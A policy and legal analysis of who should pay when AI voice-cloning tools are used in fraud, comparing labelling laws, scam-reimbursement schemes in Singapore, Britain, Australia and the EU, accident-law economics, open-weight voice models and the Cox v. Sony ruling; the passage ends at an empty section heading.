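The platform's notice depends on the evidence. If the file has a hidden label, the platform describes the content as AI-generated. If there is only the user's declaration, the platform says the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds other signs of AI generation, it says it suspects the content is AI-generated. Like a carrier's A, B or C rating, the notice shows the recipient how much the company knows.

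If a user asks for a file without the noticeable label, the provider may supply it as long as its contract makes the user responsible for labelling the content and it keeps records for at least six months. This moves the labelling duty to the user, and the records give investigators a way to find that user.

A fraudster will not declare his own deepfake, and he can cut a spoken notice out of a recording. Neither China's rules nor California's require telephone carriers to look for labels. Both laws are therefore more useful for public posts than for phone calls that use a cloned voice.

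There is little public evidence on how well companies comply with either law. An informal test by the Washington Post in October 2025 suggests that a developer's label can fail to reach viewers because platforms don't show it. The newspaper uploaded an AI-generated video, which the developer had properly labelled with standard origin data, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real, so the label did not help viewers on the other seven. The test used a single video and took place before California's duty on platforms began.

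### Singapore's fixed order of payment

Singapore has gone furthest in deciding which companies must compensate scam victims first. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, a set of guidelines from the country's financial and telecoms regulators, has applied since 16 December 2024. It covers phishing, in which a scammer tricks someone into revealing a password or other login details.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) lists five duties for banks and three for mobile carriers. Banks must, for instance, block risky actions for 12 hours after a customer activates a digital security token. They must also send real-time alerts, provide a 24-hour reporting line with a "kill switch" that freezes the account, and watch for scammers rapidly draining an account. Carriers must accept text messages with a named sender only from authorised companies, block the rest, and filter out messages containing known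 malicious links.

If the bank has failed any of its duties, it should repay the victim's whole loss. If the bank has met all its duties but the carrier has not, the carrier should pay. If both have done what the guidelines require, the victim bears the loss. A&O Shearman's *Combatting Payment Account Fraud* (2025) notes that the amount is not capped, and that a dissatisfied victim can still go to a dispute centre or court.

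*Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, a guide from Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, explains that the bank is first in line to compensate scammed customers because it looks after their money, while the carrier has only a supporting role. The regulators chose a fixed order as a "practical means for more straight-forward assessment" of who should pay, according to Business Today's *Singapore mulls having banks and telcos compensate scammed customers in full* (2023). They said at the time that they knew of no other country that included telecoms companies in its scam reimbursement rules, according to Malay Mail (2023).

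The framework's greatest weakness is its narrow scope. It applies only if the scammer poses as a business or government body, contacts the victim through a digital message, and gets the victim to enter login details on a fake website or app. The scammer must then use those details to take money without permission. MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, a notice to customers, adds that the framework excludes payment cards and business transactions and requires customers to report the fraud within 30 days of the bank's alert.

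Most scams do not work this way. In 79% of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2025, victims made or authorised the transfer themselves, according to the financial regulator's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (MAS, 2026). *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data* (Banks, 2026) puts the share at more than 80% a year later.

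The government has mainly tried to prevent these transfers rather than compensate victims. If the police reasonably believe that someone is about to fall for a scam, a 2025 law lets them order banks to restrict that person's account, initially for up to 30 days. This could help a grandmother who won't believe that the caller is impersonating her grandson, if someone alerts the police in time.

The country's financial dispute centre completed 1,523 fraud and scam claims against financial firms in the year to June 2026, according to Chor (2026), in *Fraud, scam claims against S’pore financial firms rise for third year*. Customers accepted a settlement in 63% of them and chose not to continue after mediation in another 27%. Many of these claims fall outside the framework, so the figures do not show how often the framework has led to a payment.

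A settlement can also be small. A 74-year-old woman transferred about S$1.2 million to scammers posing as bank and government officials. The bank said she had authorised the payments but offered her a 10% settlement as a gesture of goodwill, which she accepted.

### Britain's equal split

Britain deals with the payments that Singapore leaves out. In an authorised push payment scam, the victim is tricked into sending money to an account the criminal controls. These scams cost £213.7 million in the first half of 2024, according to UK Finance figures cited by the security company OneSpan (2025).

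Since 7 October 2024, the victim's bank or other payment firm has had to refund most of these losses, and the firm that received the money must reimburse it for half of the refund. Both duties apply even if neither firm did anything wrong. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2024) said the rule would improve fraud prevention and set consistent minimum standards for refunds.

The receiving firm shares the cost because it opened the account the criminal used and can notice when money moves through it suspiciously fast. FCA (2024), a consultation by Britain's financial conduct regulator, proposed guidance on how firms should handle suspicious incoming payments without delaying legitimate ones.

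The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money between UK accounts by bank transfer. It excludes cash, cards and international payments. The maximum refund is £85,000, so the Singaporean pensioner would still have borne most of her loss under this rule. Firms may deduct up to £100 from a claim and may refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, but they can do neither if the customer was vulnerable to the scam.

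The regulator reported that victims got back 86% of the eligible money they lost in the first three months. This is good evidence that the rule compensates people but weaker evidence that it prevents scams, because a refund moves the loss to the payment firms while the criminal keeps the money.

### One $10,000 scam under both rules

Suppose a grandmother gets a call from someone using a clone of her grandson's voice. The caller says he has been arrested, and she transfers $10,000 from her bank account to pay his bail.

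In Singapore, she would get nothing under the framework. The scam came by phone, the caller posed as a relative, and she made the payment herself, and any one of these facts is enough to exclude her claim. In Britain, her bank would refund the $10,000, less any deduction, and recover half from the firm that received the money, so each firm would bear about $5,000 even if both had followed every rule. The developer of the voice-cloning tool would pay nothing in either country.

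Now change the method. The scammer sends her a text message in her bank's name, she types her login details into a fake website, and he uses them to take the $10,000. In Singapore, the result depends on who failed:

- If the bank failed to send an alert, it bears the $10,000. The carrier pays nothing, even if it also failed to filter the message.
- If the bank met its duties but the carrier had no filter, the carrier bears the $10,000.
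- If both met their duties, the grandmother bears the $10,000, unless she can recover it some other way.

Britain's equal split would not apply to this version, because she did not authorise the payment. Under older rules, her own bank would usually have to refund her unless she had been grossly negligent. The two countries' schemes therefore cover almost entirely different scams, and only the British one covers the bail call.

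### Australia and the European Union

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, combines compensation with general duties to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The government can apply these duties to whole industries. Banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms face penalties of up to A$50 million, according to *Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework*, a comparison by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance.

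Victims have no automatic right to a refund. They can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties, first through its own complaints process and then through an outside dispute scheme or the courts. Companies handling these complaints must take account of any official guidelines on dividing liability (Australian Treasury, 2026). A companion paper on the industry codes includes voice calls in the telecoms sector, so a bail scam could fall within the framework (Australian Treasury, 2026). The Treasury was still consulting on these details in 2026, so it is too early to compare the results with Britain's.

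The European Union takes a different approach to platforms. In November 2025, negotiators from the European Parliament and member states agreed on payment rules that require a bank to refund a customer deceived by someone posing as that bank, provided the customer promptly reports the fraud to the police and the bank. The bank can then recover the money from a platform if the fraud came from content that the platform knew about and failed to remove. The victim deals only with the bank, and the platform has a financial reason to act on reports. This refund rule would not help the grandmother in the bail scam, because it covers only scammers who pose as the victim's bank.

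None of these four schemes makes AI developers share the losses. Carriers can owe victims money in Singapore, and both carriers and platforms can in Australia. The European deal lets banks pass some of their costs to platforms. Developers have duties under the labelling laws in California and China and under the EU AI Act, but scam victims get no refund under any of these laws.

Adding developers to a fixed order of payment would be difficult. A bank can name the firm that received a transfer, but usually neither the bank nor the victim knows which tool produced the fake voice. The unique identifier in California's hidden label could help if somebody had saved the original file, but most victims have only their memory of a phone call.

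### When each company blames another

Critics of sharing duties worry that each party will leave the work to the others. Lingo's reliance on Life in the New Hampshire case is an example. If several companies might have to compensate a victim, each also has a reason to spend money proving that another was at fault.

A fixed order prevents some of this, because a Singaporean bank that missed a duty cannot reduce its payment by showing that the carrier missed one too. It also means a carrier pays nothing for its own failure whenever the bank has failed. The regulators said their approach gives all parties an incentive to stay vigilant, but a carrier's incentive weakens if it expects banks to fail often.

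The argument can also resume over causation. A&O Shearman describes a bank as liable for the whole loss if it breaches any of its duties, while MariBank tells customers that it will bear losses that "arose from" its failure. Under MariBank's wording, a bank that did not send an alert might argue that the customer would have lost the money anyway because they were asleep.

Britain's equal split leaves much less to argue about, but a careful firm pays the same share of a loss as a careless one. A firm that lets criminals open many accounts still has a reason to improve its checks, because it pays half of many losses.

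Another dispute is how much care to expect from victims. In June 2026, a Singapore tribunal left a man to bear a S$3,800 loss from a card scam, calling it gross negligence that he had ignored several warnings from his bank, according to CNA's *Man lost S$3,800 in card phishing scam after clicking on TikTok ad* (2026). Customers who ignore warnings are a real problem for banks, but a scammer with a convincing voice may spend the whole call persuading the victim to ignore them.

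### Paying for the same check twice

Shared duties can also make several companies pay to check the same facts. A firm that sends recorded reminders in an AI voice might have to prove its identity to the developer, the reseller, the dialling service and the carrier. Each extra set of stored documents adds to the risk of theft.

Supporters reply that most of the useful checks differ from company to company. A developer can check that the owner of a voice agreed to the clone, a carrier that the caller may use the number, and a bank that the payment looks normal. Only the customer's identity concerns them all, and one company could verify it and give the others a certificate. That would save money, but the others would then depend on that company's honesty. Carriers already depend on each other in this way when they trust a call's attestation, and many have given A grades to calls that did not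 qualify for them.

Common standards can reduce the cost of labelling. California requires developers to provide a checking tool, but lets them direct users to a suitable one from another company. The chairs of the European group that drafted marking rules for AI content say their rules align with California's, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). A developer may therefore be able to use much the same label in both places.

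Inconvenience to honest customers is harder to avoid. Singapore's banks must hold some payments for at least 24 hours when an account is being rapidly emptied, and MAS acknowledges that this has already disrupted legitimate transactions. It adds that many of the payments banks flag turn out to be genuine. Each extra company required to stop suspicious activity will make some mistakes of its own.

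### Proving which company failed

Ordinary lawsuits place a heavy burden on victims, because they may not know which companies were involved and the evidence of what those companies did is in the companies' records. Mozilla calls this the "problem of many hands" and recommends that lawmakers decide three things together: the basis for liability, how the companies share it, and how victims get the information they need.

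Even deciding what role a company played can be difficult. India's consumer law, for example, distinguishes between manufacturers, sellers and service providers. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, argue that these categories fit AI badly because companies' responsibilities overlap. They suggest learning from the broad scope of American product liability. Broader scope alone would not be enough for the grandmother, because the Indian law's definition of harm excludes purely economic loss.

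Joint and several liability helps a victim who has shown that several parties are legally responsible for the same loss. She can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that party must then seek contributions from the others. Suppose a court finds the fraudster 50% responsible for the $10,000 loss, a reseller 30% and a developer 20%, and the fraudster has disappeared. If each party owes only its own share, the grandmother gets $5,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $10,000 from either the reseller or the developer. If the two then divide the fraudster's share in proportion to their own, the reseller pays $6,000 in total and the developer $4,000.

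Companies object that joint liability makes them pay for a criminal's act, and many American states have limited it for similar reasons. But the Restatement (Third) of Torts supports joint liability where a defendant failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong. Otherwise, the defendant could owe less because of the very crime it should have guarded against. A voice-cloning company that doesn't check for consent might fit that description, although the victim would first have to overcome the courts' reluctance to award damages for purely financial loss.

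Hilbert would also shift the burden of proof. If a system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume that it was defective unless the company showed that it had taken adequate care. He cites the American law on cleaning up polluted land as an example of how to divide the loss. He says that under this law each contributor pays its share unless it can show otherwise. In practice the law is often harsher, because a polluter can be liable for the entire cost unless it proves that the harm can be divided.

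Neither rule helps when nobody can identify the tool. Hilbert's example of vaccine injuries may be more useful then. An excise tax on each dose funds compensation, and about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on voice-cloning subscriptions could compensate victims without tracing each call to a developer. It would charge careful and careless companies alike unless the rate depended on their safeguards, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers would pay nothing.

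## Which party can prevent misuse at the lowest cost

A levy would compensate victims without settling who could have stopped the fraud. The economic theory of accident law starts from that question. In 1970 Guido Calabresi, an American law professor, argued that a loss should fall on the "lowest-cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, whether or not that party was at fault. If that party has to bear the loss, it will pay for prevention whenever prevention costs less than the loss.

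Calabresi wanted the law to minimise the sum of three kinds of cost, as Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*. Primary costs are injuries and the precautions against them. Secondary costs depend on how widely the law spreads a loss, since losing $10,000 hurts one pensioner far more than losing a cent hurts each of a million bank customers. Tertiary costs come from running the system, including its courts and investigators.

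The company that can prevent misuse at the lowest cost may not be the one that can most easily spread the loss or the one that costs least to identify. Suppose a scammer clones a relative's voice to ask a grandmother for bail money. The developer may be able to prevent the fraud most cheaply, but a bank can spread her loss more easily, and tracing the fake voice to its developer could cost more than she lost. That is a reason to consider requiring developers to prevent such frauds and banks to cover the losses.

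### Users who cannot pay

The lowest-cost test works only if the threat of liability can change what the liable party does. This condition applies even to a user who commits fraud, whom the test seems to select because he can prevent the fraud at no cost by not committing it.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models people who might cause accidents but own less than the harm would amount to. They take too little care because they cannot be made to pay more than they own. Fraud is harder to deter than these accidents because a fraudster profits from the harm.

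Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish wrongdoers who cannot pay from those who are never brought to court. Suppose a fraudster takes $10,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. Repaying the money would cost him $1,000 on average, so the fraud is still profitable. A judgment of $100,000 would remove the expected profit if he could pay it. But if he has spent the money and owns only $2,000, no judgment can cost him more than $200 on average. Prison can deter people with no money, but only if the police can find them.

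### When to make someone else the gatekeeper

When the law cannot deter the wrongdoer, it can turn to a gatekeeper, someone whose help he needs and who can refuse it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such parties liable, with accountants and lawyers among the main examples. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the theory to the internet. It sets four conditions:

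1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter it.
2. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers him.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people, such as honest customers who face delays.

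Voice fraud often meets the conditions on penalties and incentives, because many offenders are beyond the reach of the law and the victims, not the companies, lose the money. The condition on alternatives is much harder to meet, because a consent check does little if the fraudster can clone the voice on another website. Carriers have a similar weakness, since the fraudster needs only one careless carrier, but he has fewer ways to call a landline than to fake a voice.

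The cost of preventing misuse depends on the type of gatekeeping. Zittrain describes Kraakman's "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, and "chaperones", who supervise a client closely over time. A developer that refuses any clone without a matching consent recording acts as a bouncer. A developer that reads every script for signs of fraud is closer to a chaperone, which takes more judgment and leads to more disputes with honest customers.

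### Precautions that replace or add to each other

Calabresi's test is simplest when either of two parties could prevent the accident on its own. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of two barges on course to collide, where only one needs to change direction. Effort by the other is wasted, so only the party with the lower cost should act.

More generally, they write the expected loss as *l(x, y)*, where *x* and *y* are what the two parties spend on care. The best outcome minimises *l(x, y) + x + y*, the expected loss plus both parties' spending. Precautions are substitutes if more care by one party makes the other's less productive, and complements if it makes the other's more productive.

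A developer's consent check and a carrier's check on its customers are partial substitutes. Each may catch some frauds that the other misses, but some frauds would be caught by either, and stopping the same fraud twice doesn't help the victim. A hidden watermark and a phone that can detect it are complements, because neither protects anyone without the other. Asking which of two companies should act is therefore useful for the checks but not for the watermark, which requires both to act.

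### A worked example

Suppose people make a million voice clones a month, and 100 of these lead to frauds of $10,000 each. All the figures here are invented. The victims lose $1 million a month, an average of $1 per clone. The example counts the whole sum as a loss, even though the thieves gain it, because the law has no reason to value their gain.

A developer check costs $0.50 per clone, or $500,000 a month, and stops 60% of the frauds. This saves victims $600,000 a month, for a net gain of $100,000. A carrier check costs $300,000 a month and stops 50% of the frauds, which saves victims $500,000, for a net gain of $200,000. The carrier is the lowest-cost avoider here, even though its check stops fewer frauds.

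If the two checks work independently, the developer stops 60 frauds and the carrier stops half of the other 40. Together they save $800,000 and cost $800,000, so the net gain is zero. The table shows how the answer changes with the cost and success of the developer check.

| Developer check | Net gain from developer check alone | Net gain from carrier check alone | Net gain from both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
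| $0.50 a clone, stops 60% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $0.10 a clone, stops 60% | $500,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $0.10 a clone, stops 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The developer check beats the carrier check once it costs less than $0.40 a clone, and at $0.10 a clone, using it alone becomes the best choice. Using both checks would be better still if the carrier check also became cheaper. If the carrier check cost $150,000 a month, using both would gain $550,000.

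The last row allows for displacement, in which offenders respond to a check by switching to something else. Of the 60 frauds the developer check used to stop, 40 now go ahead with another tool. The developer check's gain falls to $100,000, and the carrier check is again the best single measure. Adding the developer check to it would produce no net gain or loss. The carrier check becomes the better of the two once more than half of the 60 frauds move elsewhere, because at exactly half the developer check prevents 30% of all frauds and the two are worth the same.

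Fraudsters can also weaken the carrier check by switching to WhatsApp. If enough of them switched that the check prevented only 30% of frauds, it would save no more than it cost.

The example also leaves out the inconvenience checks cause honest people. The developer check applies to a million clones to catch the people making 100 of them. At $0.50 a clone, inconvenience averaging ten cents would cancel its gain. The carrier check may block lawful calls, and the example assigns no cost to that either.

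Finally, these sums assume that someone knows all the costs. Suppose courts had to make the lowest-cost avoider pay after each fraud. A developer knows the cost of its own check but not of the carrier's, so it cannot predict which of them a court would choose. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that such cases can lead to a "tragedy of common safety", in which both parties take too little care because each one's care also reduces the other's expected liability.

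They prefer regulation with fines, which a company cannot avoid by relying on another company's precautions. They also consider letting a party that takes precautions recover costs from the others who benefit. In the example, carriers might bill developers for part of the $300,000.

This is a good argument for preventive duties, but it relies on what Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa describe as an ideal regulator, free of problems such as capture by industry. A real regulator would also still have to work out which duty to impose.

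### Open-weight voice models

The fraudster in the example can switch to an open-weight model. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor use and close accounts. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer can do neither once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone with modest technical skill can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A safeguard in the software around a voice model is even easier to remove, because the user can delete the code.

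According to their makers, several open-weight voice models can compete with paid services. In 2025 Resemble AI released Chatterbox, which can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. The company reported that about 64% of listeners in a blind comparison preferred Chatterbox to ElevenLabs. In January 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS, which it says needs only three seconds of audio. A maker's own listening test is weak evidence that a cloned voice would fool a relative, but a scammer does not need studio quality over the phone.

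Resemble AI's hosted product requires the speaker to say a phrase before it clones the voice. Chatterbox, which the company offers for download, has no such requirement. Chatterbox adds a watermark by default, but a user can switch it off by changing the code. A fraudster who can't pass the hosted product's check could therefore download Chatterbox instead.

In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open model that could produce long conversations between several cloned voices. In early September it tried to withdraw the model by disabling the project's code page, saying people had used the tool in ways it had not intended. By then others had copied the code and the model, which the licence let anyone share, and copies stayed online. The withdrawal may have put off some casual users, but it could not affect anyone who already had a copy.

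None of this shows that fraudsters generally use open models. Downloading and running one takes more effort than paying a few dollars to use a website, and the person who cloned Biden's voice for Kramer used a hosted service. So Brookman's view that most fraudsters rely on commercial tools is plausible, but there seems to be no reliable count, and court records are of little help because prosecutors often don't name the tool.

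A company can sometimes limit a fraudster's use of an open model. Someone who cannot run Chatterbox at home may use a website that runs it for customers, and the website's operator can require a consent recording, just as the developer of a closed model can. A duty based on hosting would cover both the operator and the developer.

### Duties at release and on hosting sites

A developer cannot monitor or recall copies of an open model, so any duty on the developer has to apply before or at release. Ramakrishnan describes two ways to limit the risk at that stage. In a structured release, the developer gives trusted researchers fuller access than the public. In a staged release, the developer releases the model or its parts gradually, which allows time to discover problems. The developer can also test for misuse in advance, though users often find ways to improve a model that its developer missed.

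A voice developer can take the more specific step of publishing its model without the part that copies a new voice. When Microsoft released a smaller version of VibeVoice in December 2025, it supplied ready-made voices and told anyone who wanted a custom one to contact the company. An audiobook publisher can still use such a model, but a scammer cannot easily use it to imitate a victim's grandson. A rule requiring this would be cheap to enforce because an official could download the model and check.

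The burden would fall on legitimate users of open cloning. Researchers use open models to study synthetic speech and build detectors. A person who can no longer speak may want a clone that works offline and keeps their recordings private. Ramakrishnan adds that open release allows independent safety research and can reduce the market power of a few large companies.

Whether a restriction is worth these costs depends partly on which models are already available. Withholding the first good open cloning model could prevent many frauds, but withholding a sixth when five are already in circulation probably prevents very few. Every later developer can make this argument, so a rule for future releases would do the most good if the new models were much better than the old ones.

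A duty to mark recordings can also apply to open models. The EU AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from the requirement to make synthetic audio detectable. A watermark that the model itself learns to produce would be harder to remove than one added by separate code. However, Ramakrishnan reports that research has not yet produced safeguards that survive tampering for open models in general.

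Sites that host models for download are easier to regulate than the people who use the models. A site can take down a model, ask users to identify themselves before downloading it, or refuse models that lack a hidden label. From January 2027, California will require sites to refuse such models if they know the label is missing. These steps cost little when a few large sites handle most downloads. But users can still pass copies to each other, so the steps fail Kraakman's condition on alternatives for any determined offender.

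Zittrain saw a similar problem with file-sharing programs. Grokster lost in the Supreme Court in 2005, but in practice the ruling did not change how people used such software. Zittrain predicted that as central services disappeared, developers would face pressure to make programs they could recall or change after users had obtained them. A voice model built this way might check with its developer before each cloning. Users could remove the check unless their computers blocked altered software, but blocking it would restrict everyone who owns such a computer to stop a small number of fraudsters.

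### What incident records reveal

For a duty to compensate victims to work, someone also has to find out which company was involved. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often public records make that possible. It combined three databases of AI incidents and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Its main purpose was to compare 1,901 of these with what the companies involved had told investors about the risks of AI.

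The 1,901 incidents are a poor guide to fraud, because they include only those involving a company that files reports with the US securities regulator. Malicious misuse makes up 43% of incidents in the full collection but only 8% of this group. The records name no organisation that provided or deployed the AI system in 1,706 (45%) of the full collection's 3,828 misuse incidents.

In the other 55%, the named organisation may not have made the tool behind the fake. The study's examples of fraud include deepfake advertisements on Facebook, where the record can list Meta without showing which program made the video. The figures also do not show how often the police identified the offender, because the researchers did not count private users as deployers.

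The databases depend on news coverage, so they will miss an ordinary bail scam that never reaches a newspaper. The victim of such a scam is also probably less likely than a celebrity to learn which tool the scammer used. Language models did most of the coding, although a second model usually agreed with the first about which organisations had provided a system. The 45% therefore suggests that missing information is common, but it should not be treated as an estimate for all AI fraud.

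Resellers make identification harder. Allmendinger and colleagues normally linked an incident to the provider of the finished product, not to the supplier of a model inside it. Counting those suppliers added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. The small number may mean that few such suppliers were involved, or that news reports seldom mention them. Cen and colleagues found a related gap when they mapped the AI supply chain from public documents, which leave out private deals.

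The study also supports the view that companies have too little incentive to prevent fraud. In 42% of the matched incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation, the company's reports to investors did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. The researchers suggest that victims bear the harm and companies rarely do, partly because the law shields platforms from liability for other people's content. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study examined what companies disclosed and did not measure what the incidents cost them.

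### Economic models of AI liability

Recent theory does little to fill these gaps because it mostly deals with AI errors rather than misuse. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional, such as a doctor, who can pay for AI advice before choosing between a safe treatment and a risky one. The advice may be wrong, and the doctor can check it at a cost. The developer can spend money to improve the system's accuracy, but the doctor cannot see how much. If the risky treatment goes wrong, the harm to the patient exceeds what the doctor stood to gain, and the doctor's reputation may also suffer.

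Making the doctor liable gives him the right incentive to choose carefully and check the AI's advice, but gives the developer no reason to improve accuracy. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor may check too little. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the doctor liable is better only when it leads him to check and his checking is critical. As the technology improves, holding the developer liable can become the better choice.

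The result does not apply to a fraudster, who wants the harm to happen and has no professional reputation to lose. It fits a reseller such as an audiobook app better, because the app can check its subscribers much as the doctor checks the advice, and the developer can improve the safeguards that the app relies on. The model's logic favours holding the app liable if the app's checks matter most, and the developer liable if a consent check on the developer's servers works well without the app's help.

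De Chiara and colleagues also summarise an earlier model by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier that is closer to misuse, because it covers people who harm others with a manufacturer's product. When users can pay for the harm and everyone can see how much the manufacturer spends on safety, holding only the users liable gives the best result. When users cannot pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer cover the rest. Under that rule, if a fraudster used a voice-cloning tool to take $10,000 and could repay only $2,000, the tool's developer would owe the other $8,000. Both conditions for holding only users liable are doubtful for voice cloning, since fraudsters may be unable to pay and outsiders may be unable to judge a developer's safeguards.

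Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability applies to this remedy as well, since a developer that has to cover every shortfall may withdraw useful features.

Other recent models cover how liability affects doctors' use of AI, a company's choice of how much control to leave to users, and markets in which users misjudge the risks. As De Chiara and colleagues describe them, none includes criminals who switch tools in response to a safeguard.

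### The missing measurements

The most useful missing figure is the share of voice scams that offenders make with hosted tools. If it is 80%, and a consent check would stop three quarters of those scams, the check would stop 60% of all scams, as in the example. If half of the offenders it turned away used another tool, it would prevent 30%. If only 40% of scams came from hosted tools, and half of the offenders turned away again switched tools, the check would prevent 15%. At $0.10 a clone, its gain would then be $50,000, a quarter of the carrier check's.

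Investigators could estimate the share by collecting a random sample of scam recordings and identifying the tool behind each one, as Pindrop did for the Biden call. The sample would over-represent voicemails and robocalls, because few people record a live call from someone they believe is a relative. Software that recognises known tools might miss new or modified ones. Banks and police forces could reduce both problems by asking victims for any recordings and reporting how many samples nobody could identify.

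Displacement is harder to measure, because it requires a comparison before and after a check takes effect. Speechify began requiring verified consent for new API clones on 23 September 2026, which gives researchers a chance to make that comparison. If scams using its voices fell after that date while scams using other tools rose by the same number, the offenders probably switched tools. If total scams fell below their earlier trend, the check probably prevented some. Clones made before the change still work, so the effect could take months to appear.

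Similar figures are needed for carriers, starting with the share of voice scams that arrive over the ordinary telephone network rather than through apps. The FCC could introduce a stricter check for some carriers before others and compare the fraud reported by the two groups' customers. It would also have to look for scams that moved to the carriers without the check, or the comparison would overstate the check's effect.

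Companies already hold much of the information about costs. A developer can count how many customers give up when it asks for a consent recording, and how many of them later complete the check. A carrier can count the honest callers it wrongly blocks. The FTC can order companies to supply such data for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. It could also ask developers and carriers to test their checks on the same sample of known frauds, which would show how many frauds both catch.

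## How much a party must know before it is liable

A company may be able to stop a fraud more cheaply than anyone else and still owe the victim nothing, because most American liability rules also depend on what the company knew or intended. These rules form a rough scale, from the most protective of suppliers to the least:

1. **Intent.** The supplier must want its customer to commit the wrong.
2. **Actual knowledge.** The supplier must know what the customer is doing, but need not want it.
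3. **Deliberate avoidance or reason to know.** A supplier that avoids learning the truth on purpose counts as knowing it. The FTC's "reason to know" test is broader, because it also covers a supplier that had the warning signs and missed them.
4. **Negligence.** The supplier may know nothing about this customer, but failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm.
5. **Duties without knowledge.** The supplier must take set precautions, such as a carrier's checks on its customers, or pay for the harm however careful it was.

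Deliberate avoidance is hard to prove. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). A company that should have known the fact but didn't is only negligent.

### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026 the Supreme Court adopted intent, the most protective standard, for copyright liability. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing pirated music. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with warnings and ended with disconnection. Over those two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

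A jury awarded the labels $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The appeal court ordered a new trial on the amount and rejected one basis for the verdict, vicarious liability. That requires a direct profit from the infringement, and subscribers paid Cox the same flat fee whether or not they pirated music. But the court agreed with the jury that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because Cox had known that particular subscribers were repeat infringers and had kept serving them for their money.

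All nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company isn't liable for "merely providing a service to the general public with knowledge" that some people will use it to infringe. The copyright owner must show intent, and can do so only by proving that the company induced the infringement by actively encouraging it or sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had not encouraged infringement, and its service had substantial lawful uses.

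Both routes come from earlier cases. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued over the Betamax video recorder, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. The majority found that recording a programme to watch later was a substantial lawful use. Some copyright owners, including the children's presenter Fred Rogers, welcomed such recording, and it was fair use even when the owner objected.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the defendants' file-sharing software had lawful uses, but they lost because the evidence showed they wanted people to infringe copyright. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, had built no filters, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The Court added that the lack of filters alone would not have been enough to make them liable.

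For more than 50 years, lower courts had also held companies liable for knowingly making a material contribution to infringement. Thomas rejected that test, reasoning that Congress usually says so when it wants to make one party liable for another's wrong, and that the Copyright Act contains no such provision. Ochoa objects that Thomas ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further dealings with Betamax buyers after the sale, but Cox could stop serving a subscriber once it learned he was infringing. Lyons welcomes the ruling because it protects companies that could in theory monitor their customers. Like Cox, the provider of a hosted voice-cloning tool can stop serving a customer.

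### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. Her main practical objection was that if providers are not liable even when they ignore infringement they know about, they have no reason to meet the conditions of the DMCA's copyright safe harbour, such as closing repeat infringers' accounts. Cox's own lawyer agreed at the hearing that the safe harbour would not "do anything at all" in future, according to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*.

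Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, reply that Congress meant the safe harbour to protect companies while the courts worked out the rules, not to define liability. They accept that under *Cox* an internet provider would not be liable for serving a customer who announced a plan to pirate music, but point out that a power company would not be liable either.

That is a fair reading of the statute, but it doesn't address Sotomayor's point about incentives. Her prediction is most convincing for companies that only provide a connection. Ochoa expects websites that host files to keep removing files when notified, because the safe harbour also protects these websites from other claims that require neither knowledge nor intent.

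Sotomayor would have kept liability for aiding and abetting and let courts infer intent when a company is practically certain that its help will lead to a wrong. Cox would still have won under her approach, because it knew which connection someone had used to infringe but not who had used it. The infringer might be anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were regional internet providers with thousands of users.

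### What courts have done with Cox

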